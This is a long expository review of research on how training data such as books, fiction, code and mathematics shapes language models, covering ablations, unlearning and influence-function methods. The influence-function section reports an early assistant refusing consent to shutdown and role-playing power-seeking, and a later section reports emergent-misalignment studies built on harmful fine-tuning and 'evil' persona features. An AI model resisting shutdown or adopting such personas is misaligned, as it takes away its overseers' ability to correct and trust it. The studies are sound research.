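Older studies in English tested what a model loses when its training data contains no books. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of web pages, books, papers, code and other text. They divided it into nine kinds of source and trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full collection and others that each left out one kind. They then gave every model the same further training in answering questions and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets.

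The table shows the change in score, relative to the model trained on everything, after the removal of some of these sources.

| Source removed | Share of the data | Average change | Change on common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 27% | −4.8% | −8.0% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | −6.5% |
| OpenWeb pages | 7% | −1.4% | −5.8% |
| PubMed medical papers | 15% | −1.2% | −5.9% |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6% | −2.6% |
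| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | −4.4% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% | −5.8% |

Relative to their size, books mattered more than any other source. They contained a quarter as much text as Common Crawl, but removing them hurt performance more than half as much as removing Common Crawl did. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to the books' quality and range of topics, and recommend that developers collect more of them.

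The common-sense result is weaker evidence about books than it first appears. Removing medical papers lowered the score by 5.9 percent and removing code lowered it by 5.8, nearly as much as removing books. Medical papers seem unlikely to teach anything about everyday life that novels and web pages don't. Every removal lowered the score, so the full model may have scored high by chance, or the score may be sensitive to any change in the mixture. Only the difference between books and the other sources can count as evidence about books, and that difference is small.

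On question sets drawn from books, the model without books did 1 percent better than the full model. This is surprising if books mainly teach a model to understand books. The models were also trained on factual questions before the test, which could have hidden some of what they had or had not learned from stories. Removing books also made the model produce less toxic text, because the Pile's books contained more profanity and sexual content than its other sources, but it made the model slightly worse at recognising toxic text.

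### Making a trained model forget its books

Retraining a model for every source takes a lot of compute. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) instead used a form of machine unlearning to try to make a finished model, Meta's Llama-2-7B, forget one kind of text at a time.

Unlearning reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability the model gives to the words in a passage. The researchers did this with 2,000 samples from a collection of books. Whenever the model became worse at predicting other kinds of text, they paused unlearning and retrained it on that text until it recovered.

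To decide when to stop, they cut the target passages into short pieces, shuffled them and measured how badly the original model predicted the result. They considered the books forgotten once the altered model predicted the intact passages as badly as the original model had predicted the shuffled ones. Shuffling keeps the vocabulary but not the order, so this rule is meant to remove the model's knowledge of the passages but not of the words in them.

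After unlearning books, the model answered 46.7 percent of the questions in CommonsenseQA correctly, compared with 57.4 percent after unlearning general web text, 60.2 percent after Wikipedia and 62.7 percent after code from GitHub. Of these sources, books also had the largest effect on LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage from a novel. Unlearning them lowered the model's score from 73.3 to 63.2 percent.

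The LAMBADA result is plausible, since the test uses the same kind of text that was unlearned. Other results suggest that unlearning did more general damage. On ReCoRD, which tests commonsense reasoning about news articles, removing books lowered the score from 32.7 to 0.03, but removing C programs also lowered it to 1.6, and removing Wikipedia lowered it to 0.7. On SIQA, which tests reasoning about people's motives and reactions, removing books lowered the score from 48.5 to 43.3, and removing GitHub code lowered it to 39.8. Code is an unlikely source of knowledge about motives and reactions, so the procedure probably damaged something that many tests depend on.

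Zhao and colleagues classed books as "high-impact data" because unlearning them caused above-average declines in 16 capabilities. GitHub code and shell scripts, short programs that run commands on a computer, received the same label with 14 each. The ranking shows which corpora were hard to remove from Llama 2 without weakening many other capabilities, but it doesn't show which ones a new model needs. The study also treated books as one corpus, and the researchers note that dividing them by type could have told them more.

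Both studies used models that are small by current standards, and some newer training mixes, such as Olmo 3's, have no separate book source. Later experiments have mostly compared ways of selecting data, and they help show whether the text has to come from actual books.

### Text that resembles books

In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 30 billion tokens each. They mainly wanted to combine many measures of text quality into one, but two of their comparisons are relevant to books.

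In the first, they selected training text only from the Common Crawl portion of their collection. Scores fell on general knowledge, reading comprehension and, most of all, commonsense reasoning. This agrees with the earlier results for the Pile, but the web-only training data lacked the encyclopedia, code and scientific papers as well as the books, and the absence of any of these could have contributed to the drop.

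In the other, more revealing comparison, the researchers used an existing method that scores each document by how closely its words and short phrases match those in a target collection. When the target was books, the model trained on the selected text scored 46.9 percent on commonsense reasoning, compared with 43.9 for a model trained on randomly chosen text. This was the highest commonsense score of any selection method in the study. General knowledge scores fell by 0.3 points and reading comprehension scores by 1.1.

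The pattern reversed when Wikipedia was the target. General knowledge rose by 2.2 points, while commonsense reasoning fell by 2.1 and reading comprehension by 2.6. The same method, applied to the same collection, improved either commonsense reasoning or general knowledge, depending on which kind of text it favoured.

Zhuang and colleagues kept each source's share of the text constant, so their method chose among documents within each source rather than simply adding more books. Most of the chosen text was not from books, so the improvement must have come largely from web pages and other documents that use bookish language. For comparison, doubling the randomly chosen text to 60 billion tokens improved commonsense reasoning by only 0.9 points.

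This is the best evidence here that something in the language of books helps with everyday reasoning, and that developers may be able to get it elsewhere. It is unclear what that something is, because matching words and phrases would favour pages with dialogue and people doing things, but also long, well-edited prose of any kind. The three commonsense tests cover the likely next event in a scene, a person's motives or reactions, and the person or thing a pronoun refers to. These questions look more like stories than encyclopedia articles, which could give book-like training text an advantage in form as well as content.

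### Models with and without Books3

Copyright complaints forced Books3, the collection Meta used for LLaMA, off public sites. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to train their long-text system without it, so in *Stacked from One* they compared models built with and without it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The table gives the perplexity of YaRN and CEPE, two older systems for extending the amount of text a model can read, on passages of about 4,000 tokens.

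| Test text | YaRN with Books3 | YaRN without | CEPE with Books3 | CEPE without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG19 (old books from Project Gutenberg) | 6.15 | 6.83 | 6.60 | 6.69 |
| Scientific papers | 3.13 | 3.46 | 2.86 | 3.03 |
| ProofPile (mathematical text) | 2.70 | 2.85 | 2.22 | 2.38 |

Both systems predicted all three kinds of text less well without Books3. If Books3 had mainly taught them about stories, their predictions of the old books should have worsened most. For YaRN, perplexity rose by 11 percent on books and by almost as much on scientific papers. For CEPE, it rose by only 1 percent on books, but by 6 percent on scientific papers and 7 percent on mathematics. Han and colleagues suggest that Books3 helps because it contains well-structured writing by experts. The length of its documents may also help, since these systems learn to use distant context.

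However, Han and colleagues used published code to reproduce the CEPE model without Books3, so small differences in training could account for part of the gap. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model can answer more questions. As with the BERT models, it can change just because the training text has become more or less like the test text.

*Cloze Encounters* estimated the value of Books3 by testing whether models could fill in gaps in passages from the books. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that this test measures memorisation, and that earlier researchers had used it for that purpose. A model that can restore a missing name in a novel was probably trained on that novel, but it may be no better at understanding novels it wasn't trained on.

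### Why "books" and "fiction" give different answers

Most of the books in these experiments are not fiction. About a third of the books in Books3 are fiction, and the Norwegian collection had more than twice as many words of nonfiction as of fiction. Training on all the Norwegian books raised the total score by 3.2 percent, but training on the fiction alone lowered it. The nonfiction alone accounted for the whole gain, so the combined figure could have misled a researcher about the effect of fiction.

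The experiments also made different changes to the training data. Longpre and colleagues removed a small share of books from a varied mixture, whereas the Norwegian team ended training with 42 billion tokens of only novels and other fiction. A model can benefit from some novels in its mixture and still do badly if it trains only on novels just before a test. It may then tend to write a story when the test calls for a summary, like the BERT model that wrote mostly fiction after training partly on novels.

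Common-sense scores changed more consistently than average benchmark scores. They rose when the Norwegian team added fiction and when Zhuang and colleagues chose book-like text, and they fell when other researchers removed books or made a model forget them. But only the Norwegian experiment tested fiction separately, and fiction beat nonfiction by less than one point, which is too little to show that invented characters and plots caused the improvement.

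These distinctions matter in practice because courts and governments now use claims about the value of books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case brought by authors, the court found that "books make for especially valuable training data", according to the Authors Guild, an American writers' association. That finding does not separate the value of novels from that of nonfiction. The Norwegian project was meant to inform a payment scheme for authors. If officials used its totals directly, newspapers and nonfiction writers would have a claim to payment and novelists would not, even though the tests behind those totals contain almost nothing about stories.

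## How do influence functions trace an answer to its training documents?

Removing all the books from a training set shows what books contribute as a group, but not which document influenced a particular answer. Researchers could in principle find out by retraining the model once without each document and seeing how the answer changes, but with hundreds of millions of documents, that would take too much computation. An influence function uses calculus to estimate, from a single trained model, how the answer would change if a document were removed. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to language models with billions of parameters.

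### The formula

Let θ be all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L(z, θ) is the loss on a document z, which is lower when the model predicts the document better. The goal of training is to find the θ with the lowest average loss over all documents. At that θ, the average loss has zero slope in every direction.

Now give document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε times L(z, θ). The lowest point moves by a small amount Δθ, which satisfies

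H Δθ + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss on z rises when that parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is a table with a row and a column for every parameter that describes the curvature of the average loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as the parameters move. H Δθ is therefore the slope of the average loss at the new point, and it has to cancel the slope that the extra document adds. Solving for the shift gives Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

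The last step leads from parameters to behaviour. Let f(θ) be the quantity of interest, which for a language model is usually the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt. A small shift changes f by ∇f(θ)ᵀ Δθ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A positive value means that giving document z more weight would make the answer more likely. In a training set of N documents, adding another copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N and deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the estimated effects of adding and deleting it are equal in size and opposite in sign.

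A model with two parameters is enough to show what H⁻¹ does. Suppose H = diag(4, 1), a table with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ∇f = (2, 1). The two training documents are a story and a manual.

| | Story | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient, ∇L | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Plain gradient product, −∇fᵀ ∇L | 4 | 1 |
| Parameter shift per unit of extra weight, −H⁻¹ ∇L | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) |
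| Influence, −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L | 1 | 1 |

The plain gradient product leaves out H and makes the story look four times as influential as the manual, while the full formula gives them equal influence. The average loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter, so moving that parameter would quickly worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the training set. Extra weight on the story therefore shifts the parameter by only half a unit.

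### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian of a 52-billion-parameter model has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. It also may not have an inverse. The derivation assumes that training reaches a single lowest point of the loss, but developers stop training early, and many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well.

Grosse and colleagues replaced H with G + λI. G is an approximation of the Hessian with no negative curvature, and λ is a small positive number, called the damping, which they added to every diagonal entry so that an inverse always exists. The damping can affect the ranking. They set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, which in the two-parameter example would be 0.25, giving the story an influence of 0.94 and the manual 0.80.

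This also changes what the number estimates, from the result of retraining from scratch to what would happen if the finished model learned a little more from document z while staying close to its present parameters and predictions.

G is still too large to store, so the team approximated it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats the network's layers as independent, which leaves one block of G per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates this block using two tables of a million entries each, one recording how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together.

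The two tables yield a set of directions along which the curvature is roughly independent. EK-FAC then measures the curvature along each of these million directions, a step called the "eigenvalue correction". Along these directions, the block is diagonal, like H in the example, so inverting it only requires dividing by one number per direction.

In tests on an 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC matched the further-learning estimate about as well as a much slower standard method did, and better than plain gradient products. For an answer about being shut down, the top result among 100,000 passages was a craft tutorial when ranked by plain gradient products, and a talk about the Spartans at Thermopylae when ranked by EK-FAC. The talk shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the answer. Grosse and colleagues did not check either method against retraining because that would have taken too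 much compute.

### The answer about being shut down

The answer came from an early version of Anthropic's Assistant. A user said an experiment was over and asked whether the Assistant consented to being shut down. It refused and said it enjoyed living and learning.

To find the text behind this answer, the team needed a gradient for every candidate document. For most of the work they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens, because keeping only passages that shared words with the answer would have excluded any related to it by theme alone. They computed each passage's gradient once and compared it with many answers. The scan covered about 5 billion tokens, a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed passages with more influence than the ones they found.

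For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. HAL, the ship's computer, counts down to an engine firing and asks why its human companions cannot stay, while a crew member keeps a hand near the cutoff switch and wonders whether HAL is lonely. In the second passage, which has no computer in it, a man dying of thirst in a desert stares at a snake and is too weak to crawl away.

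Grosse and colleagues describe the influential passages as mostly science fiction about humanlike AI, often AI that wants to preserve itself. The ten passages they print are more varied. Four involve machines: the HAL scene, a household assistant that locks the door to stop its owner from buying a takeaway, a visiting machine intelligence that answers questions in a comment thread, and a list of stock chatbot replies about feelings. In another, aliens consider whether to let humanity go on existing. The others include a conversation between geometric shapes, a commentary on an American intelligence report, an anecdote about fraud at a car dealership, and an essay arguing that nobody can be forced to give up part of their body.

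Seven of these ten passages are about characters, but only four involve a machine or chatbot. The sample is small, and the answer is itself a character's speech, which may favour dialogue. Still, the list suggests that the model drew on narrative well beyond stories about AI.

People who cite this result often quote the HAL scene and leave out the desert story, which critics say changes the lesson. If HAL were the only source, a developer might hope to remove the behaviour by removing stories about rebellious computers. But a man who doesn't want to die of thirst conveys self-preservation just as well, and no developer could filter every such character out of the training data. Stories about AI could still matter by teaching a model that AIs in particular behave this way, though a list of influential passages can't show how much that adds.

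Fiction was also much less prominent among the top passages for two other answers in which the Assistant played a dangerous AI. In one it planned to make as many paperclips as possible, and in the other it said it wanted to become superintelligent and acquire resources. For both answers, the 52-billion-parameter model's top passages were almost entirely articles about the risks of powerful AI. Writers who warn about such systems describe their behaviour in detail, and a model can learn that description without also learning the warning.

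The passages matched to the 810-million-parameter model's answers mostly just shared words with them. For the shutdown answer, they included a history of Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and a news report about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". For the paperclip answer, the top passage was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. Grosse and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise more abstractly, and that the Assistant's role-playing comes from imitating examples and descriptions. They regard the results as only weak evidence against deliberate planning, because the influence on a complex skill could be spread over too many documents for any one to stand out.

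No single document accounts for the answer, either. An influence of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e, or about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, influences above 0.1 were rare, and an influence of 0.1 raises the probability by only 11 percent. Deleting the HAL scene alone from the training data would probably have made little difference.

Famous quotations are an exception to this abstract matching. When the team traced the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the most influential passages all contained the line almost word for word. In the top one, a reader quotes it in a review of another novel, *The Dinner*. A model can learn a sentence of Tolstoy's from a review of someone else's book, so even verbatim knowledge of a novel is poor evidence that the novel itself was important in training.

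The team also analysed different models from the one that gave the answer. The Assistant had been through post-training and was larger than any of the four models in the study, which had only been through pretraining. The results indicate which texts enabled a model to give such an answer before post-training, but not why the Assistant gave it instead of a polite "yes".

### TrackStar: searching the whole corpus

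In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of English web text, divided into 365 million passages, and compared every passage with each answer.

Their method, TrackStar, uses a random projection to compress each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers. Researchers can compute these compressed gradients once and reuse them for any later answer. TrackStar also corrects for curvature and rescales every gradient to the same length. Without rescaling, passages with large gradients tend to rank near the top for every answer. In the two-parameter example, a story with a gradient of (−4, 0) would have twice the influence of the original story, but TrackStar would give both the same score.

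Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on thousands of facts, such as the country in which a college is located. To check a result, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and measured whether the correct answer became more likely. This takes much less compute than retraining, but it only measures a passage's effect at the very end of training. By this measure, the passages TrackStar found were more influential than those found by a classical keyword search, but the keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact.

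Many of the influential passages reinforced something more general than the fact itself, such as which names are common or what kind of answer a question calls for. In larger models, the influential passages more often stated the fact explicitly. If the same mismatch between influence and explicit statement exists for values, the passages that state an attitude most plainly may not be the ones the model learned it from. That is uncertain, because facts are easier to locate in text than attitudes are.

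A method's score also depends on how many sentences it has to search. In earlier tests, methods had to pick the right sentences from about 300 candidates. TRAK, an older gradient method, scored 0.40 out of 1 in those tests, but 0.001 when Chang and colleagues had it search 19.6 million sentences.

### MAGIC: following the whole training run

EK-FAC and TrackStar both start from the finished model and estimate the effect of small changes to it, so they can miss a document that mattered early on because it changed how the model learned from later ones. Grosse and colleagues found a possible example. They invented a president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and wrote training sentences about him. Sentences that gave the office first and the name second had a strong influence on the completion "Zorald Pfaff". When they reversed the order, nearly all the influence disappeared, although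 the meaning was the same. They caution that real training might still connect the two orders through changes that a local estimate can't capture.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) replaced the local estimate with an exact calculation. Training is a long chain of small updates, and MAGIC works back through all of them to find how the final output would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each training example. The researchers hold everything else fixed, including the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Otherwise, two training runs on identical data can give different models, and no method could attribute the difference to a document.

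The MAGIC paper checked its predictions by removing random 1 percent subsets of the data and retraining. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual results. The older methods in the comparison, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. This is a serious reason for caution about the earlier findings, but it doesn't refute them. Predicting how one particular model reacts to losing a random hundredth of its data is harder than finding passages related to an answer, and the shutdown results came from pretraining, not fine-tuning.

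MAGIC computes an exact derivative, but it predicts the effect of deleting data by extending that derivative in a straight line. This works for deleting 1 percent of the data but may not work for deleting something as large as all the fiction in a corpus. Training also has to be "smooth", meaning that small changes in the data weights must not produce very different results, and many standard training procedures have to be changed to make them smooth. MAGIC also needs a separate pass back through training for each answer. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce this computation by handling many answers together.

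### Tracing values and personas

A value is harder to trace than a single answer because it shows up in many answers. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tried to use MAGIC to find which features of writing about animal welfare affect a model's views. They wrote pairs of passages of about 140 characters that differed in one feature, such as whether the passage told a story or described a state of affairs. As they increased the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, the measured effects shrank towards zero. Some results varied with the random seed, and the largest effects changed sign between versions of the dataset.

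Brazilek and Dunn attribute this to how similar the pairs are. Two passages that differ in a few words have nearly the same gradient, and the noise from training order is larger than the small difference between them. MAGIC had worked in an earlier study co-authored by Brazilek, which compared Wikipedia edits about animal welfare with random Wikipedia text on other subjects. The method can apparently distinguish topics much more easily than ways of writing about the same topic. This is a particular problem for research on narrative, which often aims to separate the story form from its subject. Brazilek and Dunn abandoned attribution and instead fine-tuned models on each version of the text.

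Attribution has been more successful with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) selected examples from such datasets by influence score and retrained models on them. High-scoring examples produced higher misalignment rates than low-scoring ones. But the most influential examples differed from model to model, and the study found no convincing explanation for what they had in common. Wrong and assertive advice tended to score higher, yet selecting for those qualities worked less well than selecting by influence.

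*Concept Influence* (2026) combines influence scores with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a character, such as an evil one. This lets researchers look for the data behind a trait instead of a single sentence. Like the study of bad advice, it deals with fine-tuning data, where researchers can feasibly retrain the model to check the results.

The choice of method can also affect the conclusion. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares several families of methods and warns that any one of them may give an incomplete picture. Someone who wanted to show that a particular kind of text did or did not influence an answer could try several methods and report only the one that gave the desired result.

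### Why a list of documents needs a training test

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the web pages behind misaligned personas without using influence functions, then trained models on what they found. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice and identified internal features that became more active as a result. One of these features in Gemma 3 27B was associated with requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Strengthening it produced a misalignment rate of 62 percent without any harmful fine-tuning.

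The team then ranked a million web documents from Olmo 3's training data by how strongly they activated 23 such features. Fan-site descriptions of villains, stories of domination, first-person accounts of abuse, and angry or sarcastic opinion posts were common near the top. This ranking does not show that villains in fiction taught the models to misbehave, because a feature that represents villains will respond to a page about a villain wherever the model learned that feature. The developers of the four models also have not disclosed whether these pages were in the models' training data.

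Fine-tuning on the documents had a clear effect only after a model had rewritten their subject matter as an assistant's replies. Vetter and colleagues converted up to 1,000 of the human-written texts into answers to suitable prompts, keeping their content and tone. The highest misalignment rate in any run was 4.6 percent, and 32 percent of the model's answers in that run were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, the misalignment rate in Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4 percent, with fewer than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random web pages gave a rate of 4.0 percent under the same settings, so the documents' subject matter did contribute.

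The failure of the original texts doesn't show that they are harmless in pretraining. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on a thousand web pages is very different from mixing them into trillions of tokens, and much of the incoherence may come from training an assistant to reply with web text. A direct test would add such documents to pretraining or midtraining, or filter them out, and compare the resulting models. Vetter and colleagues could not afford this, but other teams have run such tests on text about AI.

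## Does reasoning come from stories or from technical text?

The answer depends on the kind of reasoning. The training documents that most influence a model's calculations are largely mathematics and code. Books seem to help a little with everyday common sense, such as knowing that ducks live in water, and a few books for very young children can make a measurable difference. No experiment seems to have tested how adding or removing fiction affects a model's reasoning about what another person believes.

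### Tracing a calculation to its sources

Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to trace an answer about being shut down, but the method can also trace a piece of arithmetic. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied it to two of Cohere's Command R models, which had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and the same pretraining data.

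Each model answered 40 questions that called for a fact, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that called for a calculation. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. The researchers chose kinds of problem that the model got right at least 80 percent of the time. They then ranked 5 million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens sampled from the pretraining data, by their influence on each answer, including its written working.

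If a model solved (5 + 4) × 2 by recalling sums it had seen before, a passage containing "5 + 4 = 9" should rank near the top. Answers to factual questions often did rank high, appearing in the top 500 passages for 55 percent of the smaller model's questions and 30 percent of the larger model's. For calculations, the team found the answer in the top 500 for only two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's, even counting calculations told as part of a story. The sample did contain individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step problems, but in passages outside the top 500. A passage with "5 + 4 = 9" ranked 2,140th.

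The passages that did rank highly often showed how to do the calculation with other numbers. The top 100 passages included code or mathematics that computes a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. One example is a short JavaScript function that divides the difference between two points' y-values by the difference between their x-values.

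Passages that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others. Across all 5 million passages, the influence scores for any two slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 in the smaller model. As a check, the team asked a similar-looking question that needs no calculation because it states that the slope is −22 before asking for it. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with those for the real slope questions. For linear equations, the average correlation was 0.16, and Ruis and colleagues think most of it came from superficial similarities such as layout.

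Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming help, was 50 times as common in the smaller model's top 50 passages for calculations as in the pretraining data, and 62 times as common in the larger model's. A collection of mathematics and trivia was more than 20 times as common for both. For factual questions, Wikipedia was five or six times as common. None of the sources the team singles out is a source of stories. Code was also overrepresented among the passages that made the model's answer less likely, so code's high share of the influential passages does not mean that every page of code helps.

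These results apply to simple school mathematics. The team sampled a small part of the pretraining data and ignored the fine-tuning data, where the models may have learned to set out their working. The MAGIC experiments also gave reason to doubt this kind of influence estimate. Ruis and colleagues partly answer that doubt with their own retraining test. When they retrained a 7-billion-parameter model without the most influential fine-tuning examples, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. But on the questions that both models answered, the two models' influence scores had almost no correlation (0.02 on average). The finding that worked examples matter is therefore more reliable than any list of which documents mattered.

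### Taking out code, mathematics or web pages

Ablations test the same idea more directly. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, set out to build reasoning models with fewer than a billion parameters at Meta, and wanted to know which datasets were worth including. They trained one model on their full collection and seven others that each left out one dataset. For a dataset D, they calculated

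ΔL(D) = average loss without D − average loss with D.

A positive value means D helps, because the model predicts the test passages worse without it. The team calculated this value separately for test passages about code, mathematics and general knowledge. During training, they drew equally on each dataset and never repeated a document, so that the largest dataset would not dominate.

Removing FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had rated educational, did the most damage in all three areas. Zhao, Chang and colleagues attribute this to its breadth, and describe web text as a kind of glue between subjects. Removing StarCoder, a collection of computer code, hurt predictions of both code and mathematics. Code helped mathematics more than OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, helped code. Wikipedia contributed little to either but was useful for facts.

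The choice of test passages probably favoured FineWeb-Edu. The team selected passages from their own training datasets and kept only those that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. A model trained on pages that this classifier rates highly should be good at predicting other such pages. The comparison also measured how well models predict text about mathematics, not whether they solve problems.

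Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, did test problem-solving, and their result for code suggests the opposite. They assembled 10 trillion tokens in seven categories: web pages, code, text mixed with code, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. "Code" meant only standalone programs, with the comments and explanations removed. They trained one model on all seven categories and another on all but code, keeping the total number of tokens the same.

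On average, the model trained with code scored 14 percent lower on mathematics than the model trained without it. It scored 23 percent lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 47 percent lower on the harder OlympiadBench. The two models scored nearly the same on GSM8K, a set of short word problems for schoolchildren. As expected, the model without code was much worse at programming.

Part of this loss may come from the extra mathematics that the model without code trained on, rather than from any harm done by code. When the researchers removed code, they enlarged every other category in proportion, including mathematics. The result still matters to a developer with a fixed budget, who has to give up other data to include more code.

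The difference from MobileLLM-R1 may also result from different definitions of code. Both models in this comparison kept the mixed category, which includes notebooks and forum answers that explain a problem and then solve it in a few lines of code. Earlier studies had found that adding code to pretraining improved logical, scientific and legal reasoning, but Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, had counted HTML and Markdown files as code, and those files contain a lot of ordinary writing. Zhao, Fang and colleagues argue that much of the improvement attributed to programs came from the explanations. That agrees with the influence scores, in which Stack Exchange stood out more than other sources of code.

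They tested this idea by looking for mathematics that is laid out step by step. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text, ran it on their mathematics collection, and replaced some of the ordinary mathematics with the documents it misclassified as code, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Average scores on mathematics rose by 18 percent, including 23 percent on MATH and 48 percent on OlympiadBench, while programming scores barely changed. The misclassified documents had more steps and far more indentation than the MATH problems used for comparison, but they were also about five times as long, which could explain some of the improvement.

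Scores on GSM8K fell by 6 percent. The benchmark's questions usually describe somebody buying, sharing or saving things, and the solver has to work out what happened before doing any arithmetic. Zhao, Fang and colleagues suggest that a model can often solve such problems in plain language and that formal layouts get in the way. If so, fiction might help with word problems, but they did not try adding fiction.

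Some of what models learn from technical text may have nothing to do with its subject. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, which contains no facts, people or events. These models then learned more from training on language, code or mathematics than models without this first stage. The benefit for ordinary language suggests that practice in manipulating symbols can be useful well outside mathematics.

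### Why these experiments do not rule out stories

None of the seven datasets that Zhao, Chang and colleagues removed was a collection of fiction. Zhao, Fang and colleagues had a books category that combined narrative with expository writing, but never trained a model without it. These experiments therefore don't show whether stories help reasoning.

Suppose that code adds ten points to a reasoning score and novels add five, starting from 50. A researcher who trains one model with code and one without, and includes novels in both, gets scores of 65 and 55. A researcher who leaves novels out of both gets 60 and 50. Both correctly conclude that code adds ten points, but neither learns what novels add, because the difference would still be ten points if novels added nothing or lowered the score.

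The effect of one kind of text can also depend on what else is in the training mixture. For example, a model might need practice with ordinary narrative before it can apply a formula to a word problem about two trains. Removing the stories would then remove some of the apparent benefit of mathematical text, but researchers who always included the stories would attribute the whole benefit to the mathematics. Removing FineWeb-Edu took away both the explanations on its pages and any narrative they contained, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from losing each.

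Influence rankings similarly miss skills that a model learns a little at a time from many documents. Understanding the English wording of a slope problem is probably one of those skills.

The evidence supports using worked examples and mixed text with code or mathematics to train a model for mathematics. No result here gives a developer a reason to add novels for that purpose. But to show that novels are useless for it, researchers would need to remove them from the training data, replace them with something comparable and then test the model on mathematics.

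### Common sense and books for small children

Technical text seems to slightly weaken everyday common sense when the total amount of training is fixed. In experiments by Zhao, Fang and colleagues, including code lowered scores by 2.4 percent on HellaSwag, which tests predicting what is likely to happen next in a scene, and by 2.1 percent on PIQA, which tests knowledge of how to do practical tasks. Including mathematics lowered the HellaSwag score by 2.9 percent. The models without code or mathematics trained on more web pages, books and other text, so their higher scores could have come from any of these.

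Zhuang and colleagues found that text resembling books did better. An older experiment used books for much younger readers and gives a reason books might help.

Adults rarely write down what everybody knows. Newspapers are more likely to report unusual events than basic facts, such as that dogs have four legs, so a model that learns from how often things are mentioned can get a distorted picture of ordinary life. Romero and Razniewski (2022), in *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?*, found that English Wikipedia describes fires as cold 238 times and as hot 173 times. They expected children's books to be a better source because small children still have to be told basic facts, such as that rain is wet.

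Volunteers produced a list of basic statements, such as that alligators are green. In 496 books for children aged one to six, which came to only 2 megabytes of text, these statements were five times as common per word as in C4, a large collection of web pages. In 108 books for readers of about 12 to 14, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the statements were hardly more common than on the web.

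The researchers next trained BERT further on each kind of text and tested how well it filled in the missing word in short factual sentences, such as "Ducks [blank] in water". The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the model always ranks the right word first and 0.5 when it always ranks it second. The column headings name the sources of the test sentences.

| Further training | CSLB | Quasimodo, written by people | Quasimodo, from the web | ConceptNet |
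|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.149 | 0.433 | 0.212 | 0.270 |
| Books for ages 1–6 | 0.174 | 0.471 | 0.231 | 0.260 |
| Books for ages 12–14 | 0.163 | 0.457 | 0.223 | 0.259 |
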